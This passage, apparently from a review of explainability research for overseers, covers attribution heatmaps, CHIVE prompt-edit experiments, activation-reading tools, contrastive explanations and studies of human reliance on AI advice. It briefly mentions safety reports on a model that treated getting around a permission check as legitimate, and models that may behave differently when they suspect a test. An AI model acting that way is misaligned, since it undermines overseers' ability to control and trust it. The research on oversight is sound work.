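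Everyone in this experiment saw a heatmap, so it can't show whether a bad heatmap is worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports another experiment, in which some participants saw no heatmap. They were better at predicting an image classifier's decisions than participants who had trained with uninformative heatmaps, which highlighted whatever was visually prominent.

### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

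Auditors have hoped to use attributions more ambitiously, to discover that a model relies on the wrong feature. In the classic success, from 2016, LIME showed that an image classifier was identifying wolves by the snow behind them.

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues deliberately built a similar fault. They pasted every bird in a set of training pictures onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network could tell empty skies from empty forests 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds. The attribution methods highlighted those backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people, acting as quality testers, to rate from 1 to 5 whether a company should sell various dog-breed classifiers. For a classifier that relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the method. Most participants noticed that the highlighting was in the wrong place, yet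 some still recommended the model. For classifiers with other faults, participants relied mainly on whether the predictions looked wrong.

These participants saw pictures that contained the misleading background, but an auditor who doesn't know about a shortcut may never look at a case that has it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays after adding a hospital's tag to every image of a child before puberty. When they gave a faulty network X-rays without the tag, the attributions did not reliably reveal the fault. When they gave a sound network X-rays with the tag, the attributions often highlighted the tag anyway. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes that how much a feature stands out drives these explanations more than how informative it is for the task,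 which may explain such false alarms.

The 2022 paper also includes a study with 200 people, half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants who weren't warned about shortcuts did not clearly reject a faulty dog-breed classifier with any of the three kinds of explanation. The median rating was 3 out of 5 with any of the explanations and 4 without one, so the explanations created some doubt. Among participants who were warned, only those using a method that tests for a concept named in advance rejected the classifier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

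Even a perfect heatmap can highlight only what is in the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained on pictures in which a small added patch marked the sheep. The classifier often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. The missing patch explains the error, but a heatmap of the test picture cannot show it. The researchers found the patch by tracing the error back to the training pictures.

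### Finding causes by editing the prompt

A language model's answer may depend on a single phrase, the order of a list, or how the model interprets an ambiguous sentence, so there is no small set of inputs to change one at a time. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore judge explanations of language models by counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do if the input were different.

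CHIVE, an automated procedure, produces suitable test cases. It takes prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each from the model under study. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. Each experiment edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how much more or less often the behaviour occurs. Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

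A user asked Google's model Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma described the range as ending at or near 10. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. Other edits ruled out rival explanations. The error persisted when the investigator removed the rest of the script, and usually persisted when a comment explained what the parameters did. Replacing either name alone made the error rare. Gemma had apparently relied on what "max" and "min" usually mean instead of on the arithmetic.

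Karvonen and colleagues used only the measured effects of the edits, because many of the investigator's written explanations probably omit something. But an edit to a long prompt can easily change two things at once and so fail Woodward's conditions for an intervention. They discarded these edits, along with edits whose effects they could not reproduce.

They then tested three tools that read a model's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in prose, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features. An AI agent read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points in cases where the right answer was yes, and by no more than 15 where it was no.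 Some agents had only the conversation and the edit, while others could also use one of the tools up to five times.

The table gives the results for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts. Each score is the chance that the agent gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that worked than to one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
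|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second model under study, with more tool calls, and after another model had spent a night trying to improve how the agents used the tools.

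The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them, so the agents were not simply ignoring the tools' output. The natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour. In one example, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, of whom xqc is one, and this misled an agent that had answered correctly without the descriptions.

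### How far the negative result reaches

Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and observe the result, so these questions don't require an activation-reading tool. Such tools matter more when a clean edit is hard to design, as when developers want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues see their evaluation as a stand-in for those harder cases. They selected behaviours with fairly simple causes, and some of the effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. They also tested only tools that read activations, not methods that alter them. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk, perhaps because such a quirk appears in the activations as something foreign to the prompt.

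The tools could be defended as a way to suggest hypotheses rather than choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour and asked for likely causes. In at least 60% of attempts, the published cause was among the first three guesses. Four cases are not many, but they suggest that coming up with hypotheses is easier than finding ways to tell which one is right.

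Anthropic uses these tools in the safety reports it publishes with new models. In a summary on the company's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues note that the reports often describe what a model believed, for example that it regarded getting around a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have left the check alone without that belief, which is a causal claim. They still consider the tools valuable for evidence about internal states, but recommend treating causal claims based on them as only "suggestive evidence" and testing those claims with interventions where possible.

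### Asking the model itself

CHIVE also found cases where asking a model why it did something, or reading the reasoning it wrote beforehand, would have misled people. A user asked Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought mentioned that the show was a big hit. But the show was also first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

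Models can learn to judge more accurately whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model on tens of thousands of questions of this kind. Both improved substantially and came close to Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. The improvement carried over to a type of question that was not in the training data, which asked whether the model would have answered differently if the user had not given an opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and 9% of those where it hadn't.

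Karvonen and colleagues gave a different model the same training data about Qwen3-8B, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did, so Qwen's self-predictions do not seem to depend on introspection. An earlier study with the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction on a narrower task, so the question remains open. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but they misled strong models because they were confident, specific and often wrong. An overseer who wants a model to explain its answer should probably ask it for an edit that would change the answer, and then try the edit.

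### A true cause and a wrong answer

The renaming experiment explained Gemma's mistake, but someone had to know that it was a mistake. The investigator could work out the correct range from the code. If Gemma had been right, a similar experiment might have shown that the parameter names helped it reach the correct answer.

Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by making their simulated system always decide correctly. They point out that a real model can learn a misleading pattern, and an explanation that accurately describes this pattern would then be wrong about the task. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, perhaps because hospitals use some scanners more often for badly injured patients. A radiologist who read a faithful explanation of its output would learn that the network had relied on the scanner, which is a poor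 basis for its answer, but would still have to look at the X-ray to find out whether the hip was broken.

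## Contrastive explanations: why this output rather than another

People who ask why a lender refused someone a loan usually have another outcome in mind and want to know what made the difference. Few of them want a complete list of causes, which would include the applicant's income and debt, the flag on her postcode, the lender's threshold, and the fact that she applied at all.

A contrastive explanation answers this narrower question by comparing the outcome that occurred, called the fact, with the alternative, called the foil. As with Adam and the apple, a different foil can need a different answer. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a program that labels pictures of insects and spiders. If the program labels a picture "beetle", the beetle's six legs explain why it did not choose "spider". They don't explain why it did not choose "fly", because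 flies also have six legs. The eyes explain that, since the beetle has two and a fly has five.

### Lipton's difference condition

The philosopher Peter Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that explaining why one outcome occurred rather than another requires citing a cause that made the difference. His difference condition, as Miller quotes it, requires a cause of the fact (what happened) and "the absence of a corresponding event" in the history of the foil (the alternative) not happening. A sprinter's steroid use explains why he beat a rival who took none, but not why he beat one who also took them.

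The two outcomes in a contrastive question could often both have happened, even though "rather than" suggests that they exclude each other. Lipton asks why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, a rare result of untreated syphilis. Smith's paresis didn't prevent Jones from getting it too, so explaining Smith's case isn't enough to explain the contrast. If only Smith had syphilis, that difference explains it. If both men had syphilis, Smith's infection is still a cause of his paresis, but it doesn't explain why he got paresis and Jones didn't.

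A rival account by the philosopher David Lewis gives the wrong answer here. Lewis asked for something that caused the fact but would not have caused the foil, had the foil occurred. Smith's syphilis could never have caused paresis in Jones, so it passes Lewis's test even if Jones also had syphilis. Lipton avoids this error by asking whether Jones's medical history actually included syphilis.

Borrowers face the same kind of case when they compare themselves with other people, because the lender could have approved both. Suppose a colleague of the refused applicant has the same income and debt but lives in an unflagged district and gets the loan. The flag explains why the colleague was approved and she was refused. Now suppose her cousin has the same debt and a flagged postcode, but earns 60,000 euros to her 40,000 and gets the loan. Her lower income then explains the different outcomes. The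 flag doesn't, because both of them have it, and for the same reason it doesn't appear in an attribution that compares her only with other flagged applicants.

Lipton leaves several problems open. Two people usually differ in many ways, and the condition does not settle which differences to mention, or what to do when they favor opposite outcomes. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026), which translates the condition into formal logic, likewise concludes that it may not explain the difference on its own. The condition also works best with two real cases, but when the mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls, there is no second thermometer in which it fell.

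Lipton suggests that we often compare Smith with Jones as a substitute for asking what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed healthy. Too many things could have been different for that question to have a clear answer. Comparing him with Jones holds fixed everything the two men have in common, including similarities nobody has noticed.

This makes contrast useful for finding faults. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. A complete derivation of the smoke would include many conditions the car needs to run at all, and removing one of them might only stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to lead to the fault. Karvonen and colleagues used edited prompts in a similar way, comparing a prompt that produced an error with a nearly identical one that didn't.

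### Foils that nobody states

Miller makes a stronger claim, that everyday why-questions are always contrastive, even when the person asking doesn't mention a foil. The evidence includes an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, who asked some people to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a particular category. Those who described the robots mentioned more features, while those who explained concentrated on features that set one category apart from another. Miller also reports several experiments supporting the theory that people explain events by their abnormal causes. For example, faulty seals seem a better explanation of the Challenger space shuttle explosion than oxygen in the air, because oxygen is present at every launch, including successful ones.

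These findings show that people use contrasts to select causes, but not that every question has a foil. Miller notes that Van Bouwel and Weber reject the stronger claim. They think people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, but sometimes ask about a plain fact, typically out of curiosity. They think a good answer to the second kind of question traces an unbroken chain of causes. If they are right, a radiologist puzzled by a diagnosis almost certainly has a foil in mind, but an auditor who wants to know how a scoring model treats thousands of people may not.

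When a question leaves its foil unstated, the answer can address the wrong one. When somebody asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that that was where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, studied how people guess the intended foil. Their 200 participants read 15 short scenes, including one in which Sally opens a window. One group chose from three options what a person asking "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind. The other groups judged which alternative they would have expected beforehand, which was most similar to what happened, and which could have happened instead.

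Judgments of what could have happened instead best predicted the choice of foil, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for prior expectation. Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B selected the most popular human answer in 12 of the 15 scenes and GPT-5.2 in 10, while two much smaller models did so in 6 and 5. Newer models may do better, but stating the foil when asking a chatbot for an explanation, as Besch and Gerstenberg suggest, takes very little effort.

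### Comparing outputs and changing inputs

A contrastive explanation compares two outputs for the same input, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Natalie, a fictional 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An AI system recommends pilates. The contrastive explanation compares pilates with resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility. A counterfactual explanation might be that the system would have recommended resistance training if Natalie had wanted only to build muscle.

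Buçinca and colleagues point out that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outputs. If the lender either approves or refuses, approval is the only foil for a refusal, and the obvious way to explain the contrast is to name a change that would have led to approval. The distinction is clearer with a third output. Suppose the lender also offered a smaller loan to anyone who scored at least 0.3 but less than 0.5, and the applicant would score 0.4 if she cleared her debt. Her debt would then make the difference between a refusal and the smaller loan, but not between a refusal and the full one.

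Researchers use the terms "contrastive" and "counterfactual" inconsistently. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) says that people often conflate them, and *ReasonX* (2026) deliberately uses "contrastive explanation" for what most researchers call a counterfactual one. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) defines a contrastive explanation as a counterfactual one in which every change is necessary. By that definition, "you would have got the loan with a higher income and a different postcode" is not contrastive if either change alone would have been enough. Anyone who buys or regulates a system advertised as giving contrastive explanations should therefore ask which kind it produces.

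### Which counterfactual to state

With the lender's original formula and only two outputs, the refused applicant could have got the loan in several ways. The table shows four possible changes to her application, with income and debt in thousands of euros.

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 60 instead of 40 | 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.5 | Approve |
| Postcode not flagged | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | Approve |
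| No debt | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | Refuse |
| No debt and an income of 45 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | Approve |

If the lender tells her only about the first change, she learns that she should earn 50% more. If it tells her only about the second, she learns that it counts her address against her. The third makes the loan seem much easier to get than the first does. All three explanations are true, so whoever chooses among them decides what she learns.

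The common rule that a counterfactual explanation should change the input as little as possible doesn't settle which of these changes to use. The first two each alter one input, but comparing 20,000 euros of income with a different postcode requires someone to decide how to measure distance. The last alters two inputs but needs a much smaller rise in income.

Another rule is to prefer changes that the person could make. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* applies this rule to Alice, whose application would succeed if her gender were different or if she owned property. She can hardly change her gender, so the recommended explanation is about property. This is sensible advice if Alice wants to apply again. But it leaves out the effect of her gender, which is what she would most need to know if she wanted to complain, and what an auditor would most want to know.

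Miller notes that the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it may have different goals. He suggests that if the aim is to create trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be better. This seems wrong for oversight, since part of the overseer's job is to discover when trust is misplaced. A lender that would rather not discuss postcodes can mention income instead without lying. With three inputs, the lender could list every change that would reverse the decision, or let applicants try out changes themselves. With hundreds of inputs, a full list would be too long to read, so letting applicants try out changes looks more practical.

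### Who supplies the foil

When an explanation compares outputs, developers often use the model's nearest alternative as the foil, such as the answer it ranked second. This requires no input from the user, but the user may never have considered that answer.

Users can also name the foil themselves. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, recommends this so that the foil matches what the user expected. In its experiments, contrastive explanations were shorter than full ones, and there was evidence that they increased people's trust in the system and confidence that they understood it. These results do not show that people understood the system better. In some scenarios, people given no explanation were more confident that the system was behaving correctly than people given a full one.

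In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tested contrastive explanations with ships' officers supervising a collision-avoidance system. The system penalizes each possible course on seven criteria, including collision risk and deviation from the planned speed, and proposes the course with the lowest total penalty. The explanation compared this course with the original route and with one alternative the researchers had picked. For each comparison, it named the criterion on which the proposed course had the largest advantage.

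Four experienced officers watched four simulated encounters and decided whether to accept the course the system proposed. They found the explanations useful, although reading them added to the workload, and three of the four wanted to choose for themselves which alternative the proposal was compared with. In an encounter with two oncoming vessels, three of them rejected the proposal because they wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke a collision rule. The system could not negotiate with other ships, so explanations that compared its own courses could not fully address the option these officers had in mind. By design, the explanations mentioned only the costs on which the proposed course did better than the foil, but an officer deciding whether to intervene would also want to know where it did worse.

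### Predicting what people would have answered

Buçinca and colleagues tested a third source of foils, a prediction of what people would think. They analysed results from 628 people, who read descriptions of characters and picked the best of seven exercises for each. An expert in human movement supplied the judgments behind the correct answers. To predict foils, the researchers collected 100 answers from 20 other people and fitted a simple model to them. The predicted foil matched the AI system's second choice about 63% of the time. In the remaining cases, using the system's second choice as the foil would have given a different exercise.

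Participants chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 characters under one of five conditions, and then for five more without help. The researchers simulated the AI system and made its recommendation wrong for four of the 14 characters. The last column of the table gives scores on the final five characters, adjusted for performance on the first five.

| Condition | Help with the 14 characters | Later score without help |
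|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 32% |
| One-sided | The AI's choice and the reasons for it | 39% |
| Random foil | The AI's choice compared with a random exercise | 41% |
| Own answer as foil | The AI's choice compared with the answer the participant had just given | 43% |
| Predicted foil | The AI's choice compared with a likely human answer | 47% |

On a five-question test afterwards, people who had seen predicted foils scored 0.4 of a question higher than people who had seen one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). The difference between predicted and random foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), which is weak evidence that a well-chosen foil matters. Even a random exercise usually suited the character in some way, which may have narrowed this difference.

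People whose own answers were used as the foils did not clearly learn more than the one-sided group, even though those foils should have been the most relevant. They also felt less competent and less free in their choices than people who saw predicted foils. Across the groups with AI help, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

Contrastive explanations did not significantly change accuracy while people had the AI's help. People chose correctly 58% of the time with one-sided explanations, 57% with their own answers as foils and 56% with predicted foils. Contrast also did not reduce overreliance, as people followed wrong recommendations 58% of the time with both one-sided explanations and predicted foils. When the recommendation was wrong, people with AI help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone.

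The test was hard in one respect. Whenever the AI's recommendation was wrong, the predicted foil was even worse, so participants were comparing two wrong answers. But when people answered first, the foil was their own answer, which could be right, and they still followed wrong recommendations 59% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer is especially persuasive.

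The study measured learning only within a single session, so nobody knows whether the gain would last a week. Judging by the pay, a typical session took about 14 minutes. The gain also varied between participants. With predicted foils, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% on the final questions, and the others got 42%.

### Locating a disagreement and being able to settle it

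Contrast helps an overseer most directly by showing where they and the system disagree. Someone who would have given Natalie resistance training learns that the system's choice depends on flexibility. They can then check whether she really wants to be more flexible, without rechecking her age, fitness and liking for group classes. If the system has misread her goals, this check would reveal it. A one-sided explanation would probably mention flexibility too, but among several points the overseer had never disputed.

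Settling the disagreement still takes knowledge of the subject, and people who rely on software can lose that knowledge. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study of accountants whose loss of skill became apparent when their organisation stopped using software that had managed its fixed assets for years. Their own experiment suggests that contrastive explanations could help indirectly. The explanations did not help people reject bad recommendations at the time, but they left people better at choosing exercises alone. Someone who can work out an answer alone has a better chance of noticing when a system gets a later case wrong.

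The experiment did not test that last step, because participants never returned to judging AI recommendations after the final questions. They were also beginners learning facts about exercise, whereas an experienced radiologist would have less to learn from each comparison. Finding out whether regular comparisons would keep existing skills from fading would require a separate study lasting months or years.

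Buçinca and colleagues recommend showing contrastive explanations when the system is confident, partly so that people don't learn from its mistakes. But a system can be confident and wrong, and an overseer who started with the right answer would then see an argument against it.

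## Whether explained advice helps people correct errors

In most research on explanations for overseers, an AI system recommends an answer, and a person sees the recommendation, with or without an explanation, before making the final decision. The person corrects an error by rejecting a wrong recommendation and choosing the right answer.

The usual argument for adding explanations has four premises:

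1. An explanation shows the grounds of an output.
2. Wrong outputs have visibly worse grounds than right ones.
3. People read those grounds and can judge them.
4. When the grounds are bad, people override the output.

If all four are true, people who see explanations should catch more of a system's mistakes than people who see only its recommendations. This surely happens sometimes, and experiments can test how often it does with ordinary advice.

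### Why accuracy alone is a poor measure

Overreliance is following advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure both, describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Complementary performance is a more demanding goal because it requires a person and a system to do better together than either would alone, which they often fail to do. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI help did worse, on average, than the better of the person and the AI alone.

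Many experiments report only how often the final decision was right. When there are two possible answers, that figure is

accuracy = p × F + (1 − p) × O

where p is the share of advice that is correct, F is how often people follow correct advice, and O is how often they override wrong advice. An overseer whose job is to catch errors needs a high O, but accuracy can rise without any change for the better in O. Suppose a system is right 75% of the time, and explanations make people follow all its advice, good and bad, 4 percentage points more often. Accuracy rises by 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 points, although people have become worse at catching errors. If the system were right only 25% of the time, the same change would lower accuracy by 2 points.

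### The average effect

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis of 33 experiments from 27 articles, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026). Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against unexplained advice | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
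| The same, only studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means the average person with explained advice does better than about 70% of people working alone. An effect of 0.09 means the same person does better than about 54% of people who get the advice without an explanation. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice itself.

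The small remaining benefit may be an overestimate. Many of the studies didn't clearly describe how they assigned people to groups, and some excluded a lot of participants or didn't fix an analysis plan in advance. Weaker studies tended to report larger benefits. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the pooled effect is 0.07 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Haag also compared three kinds of explanation with unexplained advice. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for showing similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. These differences were not significant (p = 0.49), but the estimates for similar cases and counterfactuals are imprecise. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could do moderate harm or good.

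The comparison covers only part of what "explanation" usually means. It includes no proofs or accounts of a model's inner parts, and it has no category for defences of a decision. It counts only correct classifications, not time, workload or confidence. Haag also excluded experiments that gave explanations only after the task, to help people learn for the next one, and experiments in which people predicted what the system would do. These figures would not show a gain in skill like the one Buçinca and colleagues found with contrastive explanations.

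Above all, the pooled figure mixes good advice with bad. An effect of 0.09 could come entirely from people following the system more often.

### Explanations of wrong answers

The first premise is ambiguous because the "grounds" of an output could be whatever produced it or the considerations that support it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that chatbots usually offer supporting considerations. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that convincing but unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence.

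Even the explanations in experiments often lack a clear link to what produced the advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. The first round used no working model. The researchers chose each recommendation in advance and then calculated which facts about the student fitted it.

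*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied AI fact-checking. One claim in the study was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system judged this false, and one version of the explanation quoted a passage saying that a turbine on a good site could generate that much energy within three years. Every explanation of this type began with a statement that it would show the parts of the evidence that had the most impact on the verdict. That is a causal claim, but the researchers produced the explanations by prompting a language model to explain its verdict from the evidence, which doesn't measure how much each part affected the verdict.

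Experiments like these mainly test whether people can use a plausible argument for an answer. Faithful explanations might work better, but Haag could not check this because most of the pooled studies did not report how valid their explanations were. Even a faithful explanation would help only when the real reasons for an answer look bad, as when a fracture detector relies on the type of scanner. Gemma's error about randomNum(max, min) rested on the usual meaning of "max" and "min", a reason many programmers would find sensible.

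Kim and colleagues used ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity to prepare responses to 12 difficult factual questions. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that could reveal the error. The researchers then gave 308 people eight questions each, with responses from a fictional model called Theta that was right half the time. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong.

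By contrast, people followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. So people can use a visible fault in an explanation to reject a wrong answer, although this result depends on just three questions, which may have differed in other ways.

Readers can spot some errors only if they already know the subject. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT's help. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and each following square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer at first and noticed the error only after checking sources.

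### Whether people read explanations, and what they do with them

Spillner and colleagues set out to compare explanation formats but found that many participants hardly looked at the explanations. Participants judged 15 students each. They made a first choice, saw the system's recommendation, and then made a final choice. As an attention check, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling the reader to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who were shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction.

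This was a severe test because it came with the easiest case, and everyone who saw it had already chosen the system's recommended answer, so they had little reason to read on. The rest of the data follow the same pattern, with people spending about half as long on the final choice when the system agreed with them as when it disagreed. An overseer who makes the same mistake as the system will therefore tend to skip the explanation that would need to change their mind.

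People who made the final choice in under two seconds were right more often (75%) than people who took more than 20 seconds (67%), presumably because hard cases take longer, so the quick readers weren't simply careless. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports an earlier finding that fits this behaviour: explanations stop people from blindly accepting advice only if they make checking it easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

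When the system disagreed with their first choice, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but explanations did not clearly help. Among people without experience of AI, explanations in full sentences were the most persuasive format and almost useless for telling good advice from bad. They switched in 77% of cases when the system was right and 73% when it was wrong. People with AI experience who read the same texts switched in 51% and 37% of cases, so they rejected more of the bad advice but also about half of the good advice.

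Participants' final choices were right 72% of the time, up from 66% for their first choices. The system was right for 11 of the 15 students (73%), so a participant who accepted every recommendation would have done about as well as the average participant.

An explanation can also lead people to skip better information. Warren and colleagues let all 208 participants open two evidence documents for each claim. 83% opened every document when they had no explanation, but only 55% to 57% did when they had one, depending on the type of explanation. Participants still cited the evidence most often as a basis for their decisions.

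In an early version of that experiment, participants had unlimited time to decide whether each claim was true. Many just read the documents and ignored the AI system. The researchers then added a time limit and instead asked participants whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. This made the experiment a better test of reliance, but reading the documents and ignoring the AI may be what we want from an overseer who has the time.

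### Following more advice without catching more errors

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and a recommendation from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts set the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the model was right on 75% of them. Half the participants also read the model's explanations.

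Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not help them override wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. When 75% of the advice is correct, these rates give an accuracy of 62.4% without explanations and 65.4% with them. The gain narrowly passed the researchers' planned test, and all of it came from people following correct advice more often.

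Their main measure counted every correct final decision as appropriate reliance, which is standard practice for two-answer tasks. The best group scored 66.9%. Someone who accepted every recommendation without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, so high accuracy doesn't show that a person can tell good advice from bad.

Half the participants, some with explanations and some without, also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Disagreement between these two assessments had no effect, although the researchers had expected it to serve as a warning. But when the two agreed, people followed correct advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). They treated the agreement as confirmation, although the model was right equally often whether the assessments agreed or not. Both assessments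 also came from the same model, which could have made the same mistake twice.

Warren and colleagues found no effect of explanations on how much people relied on an AI system's verdicts. They compared explanations of the verdict with explanations of why the system was uncertain, which they hoped would make people more cautious. People relied on wrong verdicts 39% of the time when the verdict was explained, 32% when the uncertainty was explained and 36% when neither was, but these differences were not significant. All the groups had access to the evidence, so the experiment does not show whether that access limited overreliance.

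### An exception on law-school questions

Explanations did much better in one of the three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty students answered ten logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with recommendations from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions that the model answered correctly and four that it got wrong. Some students saw only the model's answer, and others also saw its explanation.

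The table shows this result alongside those for used cars and for fact-checking with ordinary explanations of the verdict. Each cell gives the rate without an explanation, then the rate with one.

| Task | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Used-car prices | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Fact-checking | 72.8% → 76.1% | 64.5% → 60.5% |
| Law-school questions | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

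The last column is not quite comparable across rows. In the fact-checking task, rejecting a verdict meant asking for more research, while on the law-school questions a rejection counted only if the student also found the right answer.

Students who saw explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the model's answers and 60% for the model itself. No group answered without AI, so we don't know whether this is complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either would alone. Each group had only 20 students, who each saw four wrong recommendations. Students without explanations caught 22 of these 80 errors, and students with explanations caught 38. Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from errors, which is probably a mistake, so the strength of the evidence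 on recovery is unclear.

Their other two experiments used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, then was 48.8% with the explanation. Confidence barely changed after students saw the answer but rose after they saw the explanation, even though accuracy did not improve.

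In the other puzzle experiment, 100 students each worked under one of five conditions. Students who read a language model's explanations recovered from 16% of its errors, compared with 38% for students who instead saw the probability a system gave to each possible answer. That difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055 across all the groups with AI help), and the probabilities came from a different model. On the law-school questions, probabilities were no substitute for explanations, perhaps because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

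### What overseers do at work

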